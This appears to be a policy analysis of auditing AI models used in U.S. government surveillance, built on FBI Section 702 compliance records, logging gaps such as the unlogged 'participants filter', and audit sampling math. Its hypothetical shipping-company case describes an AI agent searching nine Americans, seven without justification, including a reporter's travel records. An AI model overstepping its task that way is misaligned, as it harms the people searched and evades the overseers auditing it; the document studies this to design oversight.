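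Human control is ambiguous in two ways. OpenAI's contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". An auditor must establish when existing policy, which the Pentagon can change, requires human control, and then decide what counts as control. If a model proposes 80 targets and an officer approves the whole list in four minutes, a human has authorized every strike, which satisfies one reading. But the officer had an average of three seconds per target, so a reviewer who thinks control requires a real chance to disagree would record a violation.

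### Rewriting "mass surveillance" as a test

A contract could replace the phrase with conditions that an auditor can check against records. The version below would forbid running the model on personal records about U.S. persons unless the use met every condition. The numerical limits are illustrative, and the agency and the company would have to negotiate the actual ones.

| Element | Condition | What the auditor checks |
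|---|---|---|
| Data | The rule covers any record that someone could link to an individual, including purchased and public records. | Which datasets the model used |
| Person | The rule protects U.S. persons and anyone whose status the user has not established. | The facts the user recorded about status |
| Purpose | Before the model starts, the user names an open investigation and records a fact that connects each person to it. | The case number, the facts and the time of entry |
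| Scale | The model processes records on no more than 1,000 protected people per investigation in any 30 days, whether or not a human sees the results. | The number of different people, added up across all users |
| Approval | A supervisor approves uses that involve up to 10 people, and a lawyer approves larger ones, before the model starts. | Who approved the use, and when |

The port project would fail this test. Unless the analyst had shown that nearly all the phone owners were foreign, the model would have processed data on far more than 1,000 protected people, even though the analyst looked at only 12. The FBI's search for 133 arrested protesters would be within the limit on scale but would not meet the purpose requirement, because the person who ran it knew of no specific link between the arrestees and terrorism. Adding up the numbers across users also stops a team from avoiding the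 limit by dividing one large project into many small ones.

Reviewers will still have to judge purpose, and two of them may disagree about whether a fact connects someone to an investigation. Before the rule takes effect, the agency could test for this by asking analysts and auditors to judge the same 50 invented cases separately. Wherever their answers differed, it would rewrite the rule or add a worked example. With such a test, the FBI and the Division might have discovered their disagreement about vetting informants years before it reached the court. The contract should name someone to settle any remaining disputes and set a deadline for doing so.

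Precise rules sometimes prohibit sensible or urgent work. The FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2024) let staff act immediately in some cases when there is no time to amend the rules, provided the Bureau records the search terms and reports what it did. A precise rule can also prohibit harmless conduct. In the year after the 2024 law, the Division had to count 43 searches by one FBI user as violations because the user was looking for spam, not foreign intelligence. Procedures that the FISA Court approved in September 2024 now make an exception for searches that only find and mark spam. Under a vaguer rule, each reviewer would have had to decide whether to overlook the spam searches.

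## Making every use leave a record

Auditors can apply even a precise rule only to uses that left a record. For about ten years, the FBI's main system for searching Section 702 data had a feature that let staff pull up one person's messages without leaving a record. The official counts omitted these searches, and the lawyers who audited the FBI's queries didn't know about them.

### The participants filter

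The feature, which officials called the participants filter, had been in the system since 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report on which the board did not vote. While looking through the results of an ordinary query, an FBI user could use a menu or search bar to pick an FBI case number, or a phone number or email address under surveillance. The filter then listed the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target, and how often each one appeared. Choosing a participant brought up that person's communications.

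A query on the address of the target in Karachi who emails a cousin in Ohio might return 300 messages. The cousin would appear in the list of participants, and choosing the cousin would narrow the results to the 12 messages the two had exchanged.

The FBI did not consider this a second query. To a user, it probably looked like narrowing a list of search results. The filter also existed before 2018, when Congress first defined "query" and required records of U.S. person search terms. Because nobody had classified the filter as a query tool, the system did not ask users for a written justification or, later, for proof of approval. It also did not record each use.

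The National Security Division's lawyers had no access to the system, and the logs they audited contained no record of the filter. But they also visit field offices, where they sometimes watch staff use the system. They found the filter during one of these visits, around August 2024.

The Division promptly told the FISA Court and began to investigate. Its lawyers observed the filter in use and consulted technical and legal staff. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the investigation found that choosing a participant ran a new search of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the earlier results. Each choice was therefore a query, and the extra rules for U.S. person queries applied if the participant was American.

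The Division reached this conclusion in February 2025 and had the FBI switch the filter off that month. The Division could not check whether past uses had met the query standard, because it had no historical data on them. The FBI then rebuilt the filter to record each choice as a query and show the user the standard prompts. Later in 2025, the Division approved the new version, the FBI restored the filter, and the Division informed the court.

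The old filter stayed on for about six months after the lawyers noticed it. Recording its uses during that time would have preserved some evidence, whatever the lawyers decided. But a quick change may not have been possible, since witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the system was "antiquated" and "brittle".

### How much the missing records matter

The Division thought that if the original query was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches would also have met the query standard, because a filtered search was narrower than the query it started from. The privacy board's staff judged that the privacy risk was minimal, because the filter almost always returned messages that the first query had already found. An agent who could already read all 300 of the target's messages gained no new access by filtering them down to 12.

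That is a good argument about access but a weaker one about the query standard, because a narrower search can be harder to justify. The agent may have strong reasons to expect foreign intelligence in the target's correspondence but no reason to expect any in the cousin's 12 emails. The filter also made it easy to single out an American whom the agent might never have noticed among thousands of results.

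The Division acknowledged that staff might have used the filter for sensitive searches, such as those about politicians or journalists, or for searches seeking only evidence of a crime. It found no sign that anyone had, but this is weak reassurance because the records that would have shown such searches did not exist.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) correctly concludes that the true number of U.S. person queries in 2024 "remains unknown and likely unknowable". The official count for the FBI was 5,518 different search terms. If 100 employees had each used the filter to pick out one new American a week, they would have added about 5,200, nearly doubling the total. The real number could be far lower or far higher.

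The gap also affects the FBI's good compliance figures for the year from April 2024. The filter was on for about ten months of that year, and the 9,089 queries behind the figures do not include the filtered searches. Any filtered search about an American probably broke the rules on records, justification and approval, even if the agent had a good reason to run it.

The Brennan Center calls the episode "evasion" of the 2024 law, which suggests intent. The filter was ten years older than the law, so a mistake is more likely.

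The same court opinion describes another FBI failure that shows how much records help after something goes wrong. A coding error in a 2020 software update stopped the FBI's system from deleting old emails and chats on schedule, so the FBI kept more than 72 million items for too long. But it could tell the court that staff had opened 130,514 of them after the deadline and that information from them had been sent out 193 times, and it could then start recalling that information. The FBI could not give the court comparable figures for the filter.

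### Press reports on the March 2026 opinion

A year later the FISA Court reportedly objected to similar tools at several agencies. Its opinion is still classified, and the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it on 24 November 2026. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, includes a letter from the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders confirming that the opinion exists. Outsiders know its contents only from press reports and talking points the administration prepared for Congress.

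The *New York Times* gave the most specific account, according to the summary in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The judge reportedly found that narrowing the results of a search on a foreign target to one American's communications counts as a U.S. person query, so the agencies must redesign their filter tools to follow the stricter rules for such queries. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed those details, but a source told it separately that the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies.

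The CIA also uses such a tool, according to the Brennan Center, which relies on the *Times* and the *Washington Post*. The center says the FBI's tool was different from the participants filter, and that the Bureau used it "seemingly with DOJ's blessing". In October *WIRED* reported that the filters let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026). Demand Progress, which campaigns for surveillance reform, said the government had not kept an audit trail of the searches.

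According to the talking points quoted by Nextgov/FCW, the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". This milder wording sounds more like a warning about a plan than a finding that agencies had broken the rules. Both descriptions could be accurate if the government had asked the court to approve tools that analysts were already using.

If the *Times* account is right, the judge also applied a broader test than the Justice Department had used a year earlier. The Division classified the participants filter as a query tool because each choice ran a new search of the raw data. A tool that only hid the other messages on the screen might not have counted as one. The judge's reported test is whether the analyst gets one American's communications, however the software produces them. This difference could explain why the Department rejected one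 filter and apparently accepted another, but only the opinion could confirm that.

An appeal may overturn this reading. In April a person familiar with the matter said the Justice Department was appealing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center wants Congress to settle the question. She told The American Prospect that the definition of a query should cover any search for a U.S. person's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved".

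### What counts as a use of AI

An agency that runs an AI model has to make the same decision, which will determine what an audit can cover. Suppose a model has retrieved the target's 300 messages into its context window, the text it can work with at one time. The analyst types, "Show me only what the cousin wrote," and the model can answer without searching any database. If the agency defines a use as a database search, this request doesn't count as a use, even though the analyst has made a query about an American by the judge's reported test.

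The safest course is to record every action and classify it legally later. In effect, the FBI's system recorded only what officials considered a query at the time, so when they changed their minds about the filter, they had no record of its past use to review. With a full record, auditors could apply a new definition to old uses. If a court ruled in 2028 that narrowing results inside a model's context window was a query, auditors could look up how often analysts had done it in 2027 and check whether the analysts had good reasons.

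AI agents also act without a fresh instruction each time, and surveillance agencies have already had trouble keeping track of automated actions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court describes an FBI system with standing alerts that automatically marked items of Section 702 data. A marked item could escape deletion because the system might treat any marking as a sign that someone had reviewed the item. One alert, meant to mark empty items, sometimes marked emails that had no text but had header information. The FBI turned that alert off in October 2024, but it could not say how much data it had kept too long because it could not tell which markings came from automated alerts. A log of AI use should therefore record whether a person or the software took each action.

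The court was also dissatisfied with an automated NSA search tool. The tool searched Section 702 data for identifiers, such as email addresses, that the agency was already targeting under Executive Order 12333, which covers foreign intelligence collection outside FISA. Nobody confirmed that these searches met the query standard. The government conceded that the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, but argued that the agency's policies compensated for the difference. The court was not fully persuaded and demanded more information.

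An AI agent can create the same problem by relying on a reason someone gave for something else. An analyst may have a good reason to ask about a smuggling ring, and the agent may then search for a ring member's landlord. The log has to link that search to the analyst's reason so an auditor can decide whether the reason still applies.

### The events to log

When an FBI employee runs a U.S. person query, the system records the written justification, the search term, the date and the employee's name. An auditor can learn a good deal from this record about a single search on a single name. A request to an AI model can also trigger tool calls, in which the model uses other software to, for example, search a database or send a file. A log of AI use would need to record at least the events below.

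| Event | What to record | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full wording, any attached files and the earlier conversation | What the user asked for |
| User | The individual's account, even if a team shares the tool | Who is answerable for the request |
| Stated purpose | The case number, the reason and the time the user entered it | Whether the user had a reason before starting |
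| Documents retrieved | An identifier for every document the model received, and its database | Whose information the model processed |
| Tool call | The tool, the exact input, the result and the time | What the model did besides writing an answer |
| Search an agent starts by itself | The search term, the database and the request that led to it | Which people the agent looked up without a specific instruction |
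| Output | The full answer, including refusals and answers the user discarded | What the user learned |
| Where the output went | Every export, message or report that contains it, and the recipients | Who else has the information |

Each entry should include the number of the request that started the work. If one agent passes part of a task to another, the second agent's entries need the same number. Otherwise an auditor may find a search on an American and have no way to trace it to the analyst responsible. The log should also record the model version, because the same prompt can lead to different searches after an update.

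Some tasks run without a new prompt each time. If an analyst tells an agent to check every night for new messages from a port, each night's run should have its own entry with the standing instruction and the name of the analyst who set it up.

The main objection to such a log is that it would be a sensitive collection of information about Americans. The agency can reduce the risk by storing document identifiers instead of copies and by limiting who can read the log. But identifiers are useful only as long as the documents exist. The FBI generally must delete unreviewed Section 702 data five years after the certification authorizing its collection expires, so auditors would have to look at the documents before then.

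Logging every search would also produce more entries than any team could read. At 15,000 requests a day and 40 searches per request, the log would gain 600,000 search entries daily. An agency with too many entries can still choose which to review, but it cannot recover entries it never made.

### One request and forty searches

A hypothetical case illustrates why it matters what the agency logs. An analyst is investigating a foreign shipping company suspected of smuggling pump parts. The analyst enters the case number and asks an AI agent, "Who has been in touch with this company's purchasing office since January, and who deserves a closer look?" The agent then runs 40 searches in three databases, which hold intercepted messages, travel records and purchased location data.

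Assume the agency requires specific facts to justify each search on an American, whichever database it is in.

| What the agent searched for | Searches | On Americans | On Americans, with specific facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's name | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The email addresses of six foreign employees | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The names of 25 outside contacts | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Other spellings of two foreign names | 2 | 0 | 0 |
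| Travel and location records on three of the contacts | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 15 | 6 |

The first results gave the agent good grounds to look up two of the nine Americans, a freight broker and a bank employee who had discussed false invoices with the company. It had no such grounds for the other seven, including a reporter who had sent the company a list of questions. The agent still decided that the reporter deserved a closer look and also searched for the reporter's travel and location records.

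A log of prompts alone would contain one entry, in which a named analyst with an open case asks a reasonable question about a foreign company and mentions no American. An auditor would approve it, and the agency could report a compliance rate of 100 percent. With a log of every search, the auditor would find 15 searches on nine Americans. Nine of those searches broke the rule, so the compliance rate for searches on Americans would be 40 percent.

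Adding the output to the prompt log would help, since the agent's answer names the broker, the bank employee and the reporter. But the auditor still would not learn about the six Americans the agent looked up but left out of its answer. They might include a dentist and a hotel clerk whose messages the model processed for no good reason.

A log of searches alone has the opposite weakness, because it misses what the agent does with messages it has already retrieved. If the analyst next types, "Show me everything the reporter wrote to them," the agent can answer without a 41st search because those messages are already in its context window. This is the AI equivalent of the participants filter, and it would show up only in the prompt and the output.

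The analyst then pastes the answer into an email to two colleagues in another office. If auditors later decide that the agency should never have searched for the reporter, they will want everyone who received the answer to delete it. They can identify the two colleagues only if the log records where the answer went.

If the analyst told the agent to repeat the task every night, it would run about 1,200 searches in 30 days, but a log of prompts would gain only one more entry.

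### Testing for actions that leave no record

A well-designed log can still fail if one feature bypasses it, and reviewers cannot discover the bypass by reading the log. The Division found the participants filter only because its lawyers visited a field office. Earlier visits over a decade had apparently missed it, so occasional observation is not dependable either.

FBI and Division staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they would benefit from a test version of the search system, where they could look for features that might cause violations without touching real data. The system was too old to support one. An agency installing an AI model can require a test version from the start. Auditors would get an account with invented data, use every feature and check that each action produced the expected log entries. They could, for example, give the agent a task that needs exactly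 40 searches and confirm that the log shows 40.

They would have to repeat the test after each software update and whenever an agent gained a new tool, since either change could introduce an unrecorded action. The test would not reveal an employee who later turned the log off or used a model outside the official system. To catch either, auditors need a measure of activity that someone else keeps.

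## Approvals, labels and reasons supplied by users

Users supply some of the most important entries in even a complete log. When an FBI employee searches Section 702 data, the system can record the search term and time automatically, but the employee has to enter whether the term belongs to an American, why the search is justified and who approved it. Tens of thousands of these user-supplied entries were wrong in 2021.

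### How one label switches off other checks

In 2019 the FBI began making users label each search term as a U.S. person term, a presumed U.S. person term or "other". If a user chose either of the first two, the system hid any Section 702 content until the user gave a reason for the search. Users who chose "other" could read the results without giving one.

The National Security Division found more than 60,000 mislabeled queries in 2021, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Over 90 percent (at least 54,000) were undermarks, in which a user searched for an American without labeling the search that way. The opposite mistake, an overmark, distorts the statistics but otherwise only gives a foreigner extra protection.

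Undermarks are serious because later checks depend on the label. Under the 2024 law, the label determined whether a query needed a written reason and a lawyer's approval, whether it entered the official count, and whether the Division was certain to review it. A user who chose the wrong label avoided all four. In one set of reviews after the law passed, 57 of 64 mislabeled queries about Americans had also run without the required approval.

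Many of these errors were probably honest, since an email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality. But the wrong label also saved users work. One employee labeled a query on an American as foreign to see the results without writing a reason, even though the query met the query standard.

Software can catch some wrong labels. The FBI's internal auditors developed a training tool, the Query Assistant, that detects items such as U.S. phone numbers and Social Security numbers and prompts users to confirm a label that doesn't match. Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has gone further by requiring a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 query, whether or not it concerns an American, so a wrong label no longer lets anyone skip those steps. Staff there told the inspector general that the lawyers could handle the work, although witnesses elsewhere worried about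 the burden on people who run hundreds of queries.

### From a menu to written facts

The FBI's first version of the written reason, in 2019, was mostly a menu of common justifications, such as that the person was the subject of an investigation or had been in contact with a surveillance target, though users could also write their own. In September 2021 the FISA Court said it was "questionable how effectively" this produced the statement of facts that the rules required. A reviewer can't tell from "in contact with a target" which target is meant, how recent the contact was or why it matters, and a user can select it without considering those questions.

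That fall the FBI began requiring users to write out the specific facts before they opened the results. The Division then found several cases in which staff had used work-arounds to read the results without entering a reason. In September 2023 the FBI eliminated the work-arounds by requiring users to enter the reason before they ran the search. This change also makes the reason better evidence, because someone who has already run a search may know whether it found anything and can shape the reason to fit.

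Of the queries the Division reviewed, about 9.4 percent failed the query standard in 2021, 3.1 percent in 2022 and less than 1 percent in the year from April 2024. The inspector general thinks written reasons contributed to the decline, because they made users think through the standard and gave reviewers something to assess. But the FBI made several other changes in the second half of 2021, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the written reasons.

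### Batch jobs and the donor search

In the donor search, the batch tool let the analyst use one concern about a campaign to justify searches on more than 19,000 people, although only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence. Without the tool, the analyst would have needed a separate reason for each donor, which would have taken more than 600 hours at two minutes each. The analyst would have had nothing to write for nearly all of them, and someone might have noticed the lack of facts. Batch jobs also multiplied labeling errors and caused many of the undermarks in 2021.

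The government had proposed a partial remedy in 2018. Under a draft procedure described by Lawfare, an FBI lawyer would approve certain batch queries before anyone reviewed the Section 702 results. That might have kept staff from reading Americans' messages, but the improper searches would already have run. In June 2021 the FBI began requiring approval before the search for batches of 100 or more queries. It extended the rule in September 2023 to batches of any size, so a user with 99 names could no longer run them without approval.

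From 2019 through 2021, the Division found tens of thousands of improper queries in batch jobs. After September 2023, when every batch job needed approval, it reviewed them all and found two that failed the query standard. Staff also ran far fewer batch jobs, with 51 approved ones between March and May 2022 and one between September and November 2023. Approval doesn't explain all of that decline, because in September 2023 the FBI also removed FISA data from DIVS, the database in which staff had run many of the large batch jobs.

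### Leaving the data out by default

The FBI originally included Section 702 data by default so that staff would not miss signs of a threat. In mid-2021, at the Justice Department's direction, it made the data opt-in, and then added a reminder for users who left the data out.

The FISA Court saw "a precipitous decline" in U.S. person queries in the three months after the switch and thought the new setting was the only apparent explanation. This is unusually good evidence for a single reform, because the effect was large and immediate. The decline mainly shows that staff stopped making unintended searches.

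The FBI's internal auditors also tried to measure the combined effect of the new default, batch approvals and new training. In their samples, 82 percent of 2,159 queries from the year to March 2021 met the query standard, compared with 96 percent of 558 queries from July 2021 to March 2022. Part of the difference may come from the auditors, since Division staff thought they had become better at applying the standard between the two audits.

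### What a lawyer's approval changed

After the 2024 law passed, the FBI let only lawyers approve U.S. person queries. In the first year, 68 of the 9,089 queries the Division reviewed failed the query standard, mostly because users did not run the search as approved. Some users made typing errors, and in 12 cases users left out an approved limiter, which restricts a search to certain case files or dates.

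These mistakes were possible because the approval form and the search system were separate. A user got approval on the form, then retyped the search in the system and entered the approver's name and the date. In one case, a user correctly wrote on the form that seven queries concerned the media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. The lawyer who approved the form did not remind the user to get that approval, and the user ran the searches without it and without marking them as sensitive. Several witnesses wanted the FBI to build the forms into the search system, but the system was too old.

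Approval probably prevented some bad searches. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director for most of that year, told the inspector general that he examined each sensitive request in detail and declined several. Other witnesses recalled him sending some back for changes. The Division found no sensitive query that year that failed the query standard. But the FBI did not track the requests that Abbate refused, so auditors cannot tell how often he changed the outcome. When auditors see only approvals, they also cannot tell whether all the requests were good or the approver wasn't reading them.

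The official violation rates also leave out the unapproved searches that staff ran through the participants filter. Goitein (2026) called this omission an "enormous caveat" in testimony to Congress.

### The Woods files

The FBI has a much older system for documenting reasons and having supervisors approve them, which covers applications for individual court orders under the older parts of FISA. In 2001, after the FISA court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, the FBI adopted the Woods procedures. The agent on the case must compile a folder, called a Woods file, with a document to support every fact in the application. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form confirming that they have checked each fact.

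In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found serious errors in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former aide to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. To check whether the problem was wider, auditors visited eight field offices and chose 29 applications about U.S. persons from more than 700 at those offices, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020). The FBI could not find the original Woods files for four of the 29. In March 2020 the inspector general reported apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 applications whose files were available, an average of about 20 per application.

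The final report, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), states that the Justice Department told the FISA Court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. The department considered four of them material, meaning relevant to whether the court should find probable cause. In another 209 instances, the Woods file lacked adequate support for a statement, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. An inventory of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 missing or incomplete Woods files, including the four identified earlier.

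Lawfare argued that the inspector general's summary made a collection of "mostly technical mistakes" sound worse than it was, since none had affected the outcome of an application. This argument has some merit. The FBI flagged only 64 of about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it rechecked. The auditors also chose their sample by judgment instead of at random, so it does not give a reliable error rate for all applications.

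But the supervisors had certified that the files supported every fact. More than 400 documentation failures had passed that check, whether or not they mattered to the court. Some were not trivial. One application said that a target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, while the file placed the trip on a different continent. Skipping a step could also matter a great deal. In the Page case, agents did not show their description of Christopher Steele, an important source, to the agent who handled him. That agent later said he would not have approved it.

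The inspector general could not tell how carefully supervisors had reviewed the files, because a signature was usually the only evidence. The first 14 applications averaged about 190 factual statements, so a proper review would have taken considerable time. Supervisors were also close to the investigations and could easily assume that a familiar claim was true. The inspector general recommended better evidence of supervisors' reviews and asked the FBI to consider having someone independent verify the files.

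Approval by more senior officials does not necessarily prevent errors. Margulies notes that senior Justice Department lawyers approved the Page application after FBI leaders encouraged them to do so by stressing that the Bureau had better information. He proposes a review by officials who would reconsider the request from the beginning. The Woods files were still useful because auditors could compare them with the applications and find errors that the supervisors had missed.

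### Choosing controls for an AI model

The surveillance record most strongly supports restrictive defaults, followed by advance approval of specific searches. It supports a general sign-off much less.

A box for stating a purpose is worth having if the analyst must enter facts in it before the model starts. A menu with an option such as "counterterrorism research" would repeat the FBI's 2019 mistake. The software can check some of these facts, for instance by rejecting a case number if the case is closed or the analyst isn't assigned to it. Beyond those checks, the box mainly helps reviewers, since a determined user can write something false. It should appear for every task, because an analyst who asks about a foreign company may not know which Americans the model will find.

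A supervisor's sign-off works better when the decision is small. The FBI's lawyers considered particular queries and the facts behind them, whereas the supervisors of Woods files had to vouch for everything in a long application. A supervisor who receives a transcript of an AI agent's work, with 40 searches and hundreds of retrieved documents, is in much the same position as the Woods supervisors. It would be better to ask someone outside the investigation whether the evidence justifies a search on each named American. The approver should record the fact that decided the request, and the system should keep a record of refusals.

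Approving an agent's whole task in advance is even riskier, because the approver does not yet know which searches the agent will choose. In the shipping company example, a lawyer would probably have approved the analyst's question, and the agent would then have searched for nine Americans, seven of them without specific facts to support the search.

The lawyer could instead approve the searches on the company and its foreign employees, and require the agent to stop before searching for any American. The agent would present the nine names together, with the evidence for each. The lawyer could approve the freight broker and the bank employee and refuse the other seven, including the reporter. The software has to enforce these limits, because FBI users often forgot the limiters on their own approved searches. These pauses will slow urgent work, so the agency would need an emergency exception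 like the one in the 2024 law for threats to life, with a review afterward.

Restrictive defaults have the best evidence behind them, and they don't depend on a user's memory or an approver's attention. An agency could start every task with the agent cut off from intercepted messages, travel records and purchased data. Only the analyst could switch on the databases needed for the task, and access would end with the task. If the analyst in the shipping case had switched on only the intercepted messages, the agent could not have run its six searches of travel and location records. Four of those searches were justified, and the default would have blocked them too. It also would not stop an analyst from switching on a database for a bad reason.

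The FBI's record contains no direct test of justifications drafted by a model. The Query Assistant's developers were exploring machine learning to help users write them, but the inspector general finished the review before anyone could assess the tool's effect. The closest precedent is the 2019 menu, which also supplied users with ready-made reasons. A model's draft would be more specific and persuasive, which could make the problem worse. A user could approve it without considering the standard, and a reviewer could no longer use it to judge whether the user understood the rule.

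A safer use of the model is to check what the analyst has written. It could flag a reason that contains no fact about the person named, or that the case file contradicts. If an agency does allow the model to draft reasons, it should log each draft beside the version the analyst submitted, with a link to the document behind each fact. Auditors could then see how often analysts accepted drafts unchanged, and check whether the linked documents contained the facts.

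## Choosing which records to review

A log and a written reason help an auditor only if someone reads them. In the year after the 2024 law, the National Security Division read the record of every FBI query that the user had labeled as being about a U.S. person, roughly 175 a week. If an agency's analysts send an AI model 15,000 requests a day, they will produce 175 records in about six minutes of an eight-hour workday. The agency's auditors will have to leave most records unread, and how they choose which ones to read will determine which misuse they can find.

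### Four ways to choose

In a full review, auditors read every record in some category. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to do this for the FBI's labeled U.S. person queries, within 180 days of each query and until April 2026 at the latest. The Division also reviews every U.S. person query at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, and every U.S. person search term the NSA approves. A full review can't leave out a rare violation by chance, but it can leave one out if the record falls outside the category. In the FBI's case, that depends on a label the user chose.

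In a random sample, every record has the same chance of selection, so auditors can estimate how common violations are among the records they did not read. Users also can't predict which records will be reviewed.

Auditors can also target particular users or offices. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the Division planned to review the FBI's offices in Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles every other year and the others every three or four years. The Division's lawyers interview users and supervisors during these reviews, so they learn things that aren't in the logs. But each recent review covered only 60 to 90 days of queries, and 90 days is about 6 percent of a four-year cycle.

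An automated screen is software that examines every record and flags some for a person to read. It can cover millions of records cheaply, but it flags some proper uses and misses some violations.

The Division combines several of these methods. It reviews all batch jobs and all sensitive queries, and samples the queries that users labeled as not about Americans. An agency could divide its AI records similarly, reviewing every record only in small categories where a single violation would be serious.

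People also change their behavior based on which records auditors review. The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff may be reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. If so, they avoid the approval form and the query audit, and may see more of Americans' messages than a narrow search would show. Likewise, if auditors reviewed only the AI requests that name an American, analysts would have a reason to describe people without naming them. Randomly sampling all requests gives some protection, because analysts can't keep a request out of the sample by rewording it.

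### What the 2024–25 audits found

The Division reviewed 9,089 labeled U.S. person queries from the year that began on 20 April 2024. It found 127 noncompliant, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The total includes repeated searches for the same term, so it isn't comparable with ODNI's yearly counts.

| What went wrong | Queries |
|---|---|
| The user mistyped the search term | 37 |
| The user left out a limiter or searched too broadly | 13 |
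| The user had too few facts to justify the query | 18 |
| The user did not get a lawyer's approval | 49 |
| The user's written reason was inadequate | 3 |
| The user did not get the Deputy Director's approval for queries about the media | 7 |
| Total | 127 |

The published categories add up to 127 only if the 49 queries without a lawyer's approval include two sensitive queries whose approval had expired, which seems likely. Of those 49, 23 came in the first two months of the new approval requirement, so some of those users were probably still adjusting. A typing error violates the query standard because the user has no facts about whoever the misspelled term identifies.

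Three field offices reported another four noncompliant queries themselves. That is very few compared with the 127, and suggests that self-reporting cannot replace a review, although staff may not have bothered to report errors they expected the auditors to find.

The Division also checked queries that users had labeled as not about Americans. It drew a random sample of 498 from May and June 2024, covering 45 field offices and seven headquarters units, and found four violations. Two were undermarks, one was a typing error and one was a search for spam. In separate reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, it examined 10,667 such queries and found 149 violations. Of these, 64 were undermarks and 43 were one user's searches for spam. The other 42 included typing errors, missing limiters and misapplications of the query standard.

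### What the rates cover and leave out

The compliance rate in the office reviews was also 98.6 percent, but the two rates reflect different problems. Of the 127 violations among labeled queries, 59 met the query standard and broke only a procedural rule. In the office reviews, the largest group was undermarks, two of which were also sensitive queries.

A compliance rate counts a misspelled name the same as an unjustified search on a reporter. It also depends on what reviewers count as one violation. The privacy board's staff explain that if two of the 50 phone numbers in a batch job fail the query standard, all 50 queries count as noncompliant. An audit of AI use should therefore report how many people made improper requests and how many Americans those requests affected, as well as the share of requests that broke a rule.

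The office reviews can't give a rate for the whole FBI, because the Division did not choose the offices at random. The sample of 498 queries is a better guide, but it is small. It contained two undermarks, or 0.4 percent, and the true share could plausibly be from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. If FBI staff labeled 100,000 queries in a year as not about Americans, about 400 would be undermarks at the sample's rate, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,400. So a full review of the labeled U.S. person queries could easily have missed more violations than the 127 it found.

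These rates exclude searches through the participants filter and violations that the Division failed to recognize. The inspector general relied on the Division's judgments, so there is no independent measure of how often the Division was wrong.

### How large a random sample must be

Suppose a share *p* of all records are violations, and auditors draw *n* records at random. The chance that any one record is proper is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are proper is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore

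1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this formula to a sample of 498, the size the Division used.

| Share of records that are violations | Chance that a sample of 498 contains one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 percent | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39 percent | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 percent | 30,000 |

A few hundred records are enough to detect a common misunderstanding, such as agents routinely vetting informants in the wrong database, but nearly useless for detecting rare misuse. If one record in 10,000 contained a violation, a sample of 30,000 would contain an average of three and take 1,000 hours to read at two minutes a record.

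The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize a violation when they read one. If they recognize only half of violations, they need to review about 60,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 records.

As a rule of thumb, auditors who find no violations in a sample of *n* records can be 95 percent confident that the true share of violations is below 3/*n*. For 498 records, that limit is about 0.6 percent, which would be 18,000 violations among 3 million AI requests. An agency that reports a clean sample should also publish this upper limit, so that readers don't take "no violations found" to mean that there were none.

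### Why violations cluster

A person who misunderstands a rule tends to break it repeatedly. The user with the outdated guidance made 37 of the Division's 66 undermarks. Only two of the 66 came from the random sample, so that user made at least 35 of the 64 in the office reviews. With the 43 spam searches included, one or two people accounted for at least 78 of the 149 violations, more than half.

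From December 2023 to May 2024, the official rate of noncompliant FBI queries was 5.29 percent. The privacy board's staff report that one analyst's misunderstanding largely caused this rate, which would have been 1.61 percent without the analyst's errors. If the Division had reviewed a set of offices that excluded this analyst's, the official rate would have been about a third as high, even with no change in anyone's behavior.

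The 10,667 queries came from only 19 parts of the FBI, and many came from the same people, so they provide much less evidence about the Bureau as a whole than 10,667 independently sampled queries would. But violations are easier to fix when they are clustered. New guidance for one user could have prevented more than half the undermarks.

Auditors can account for clustering by sampling users as well as records. Suppose 1,000 analysts send 3 million requests a year and auditors have time to read 5,000. One heavy user sends 3,000 requests, including 300 that are misuse, while a light user sends 50, including ten that are misuse.

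If the auditors draw 5,000 requests at random from the whole log, they have a 39 percent chance of picking at least one of the heavy user's violations but less than a 2 percent chance of picking one of the light user's. If they instead read five random requests from each analyst, which is the same workload, the chances are 41 percent for the heavy user and 69 percent for the light user. The second method barely changes the odds for the heavy user, but it makes auditors much more likely to catch someone who seldom uses the model but often misuses it when they do.

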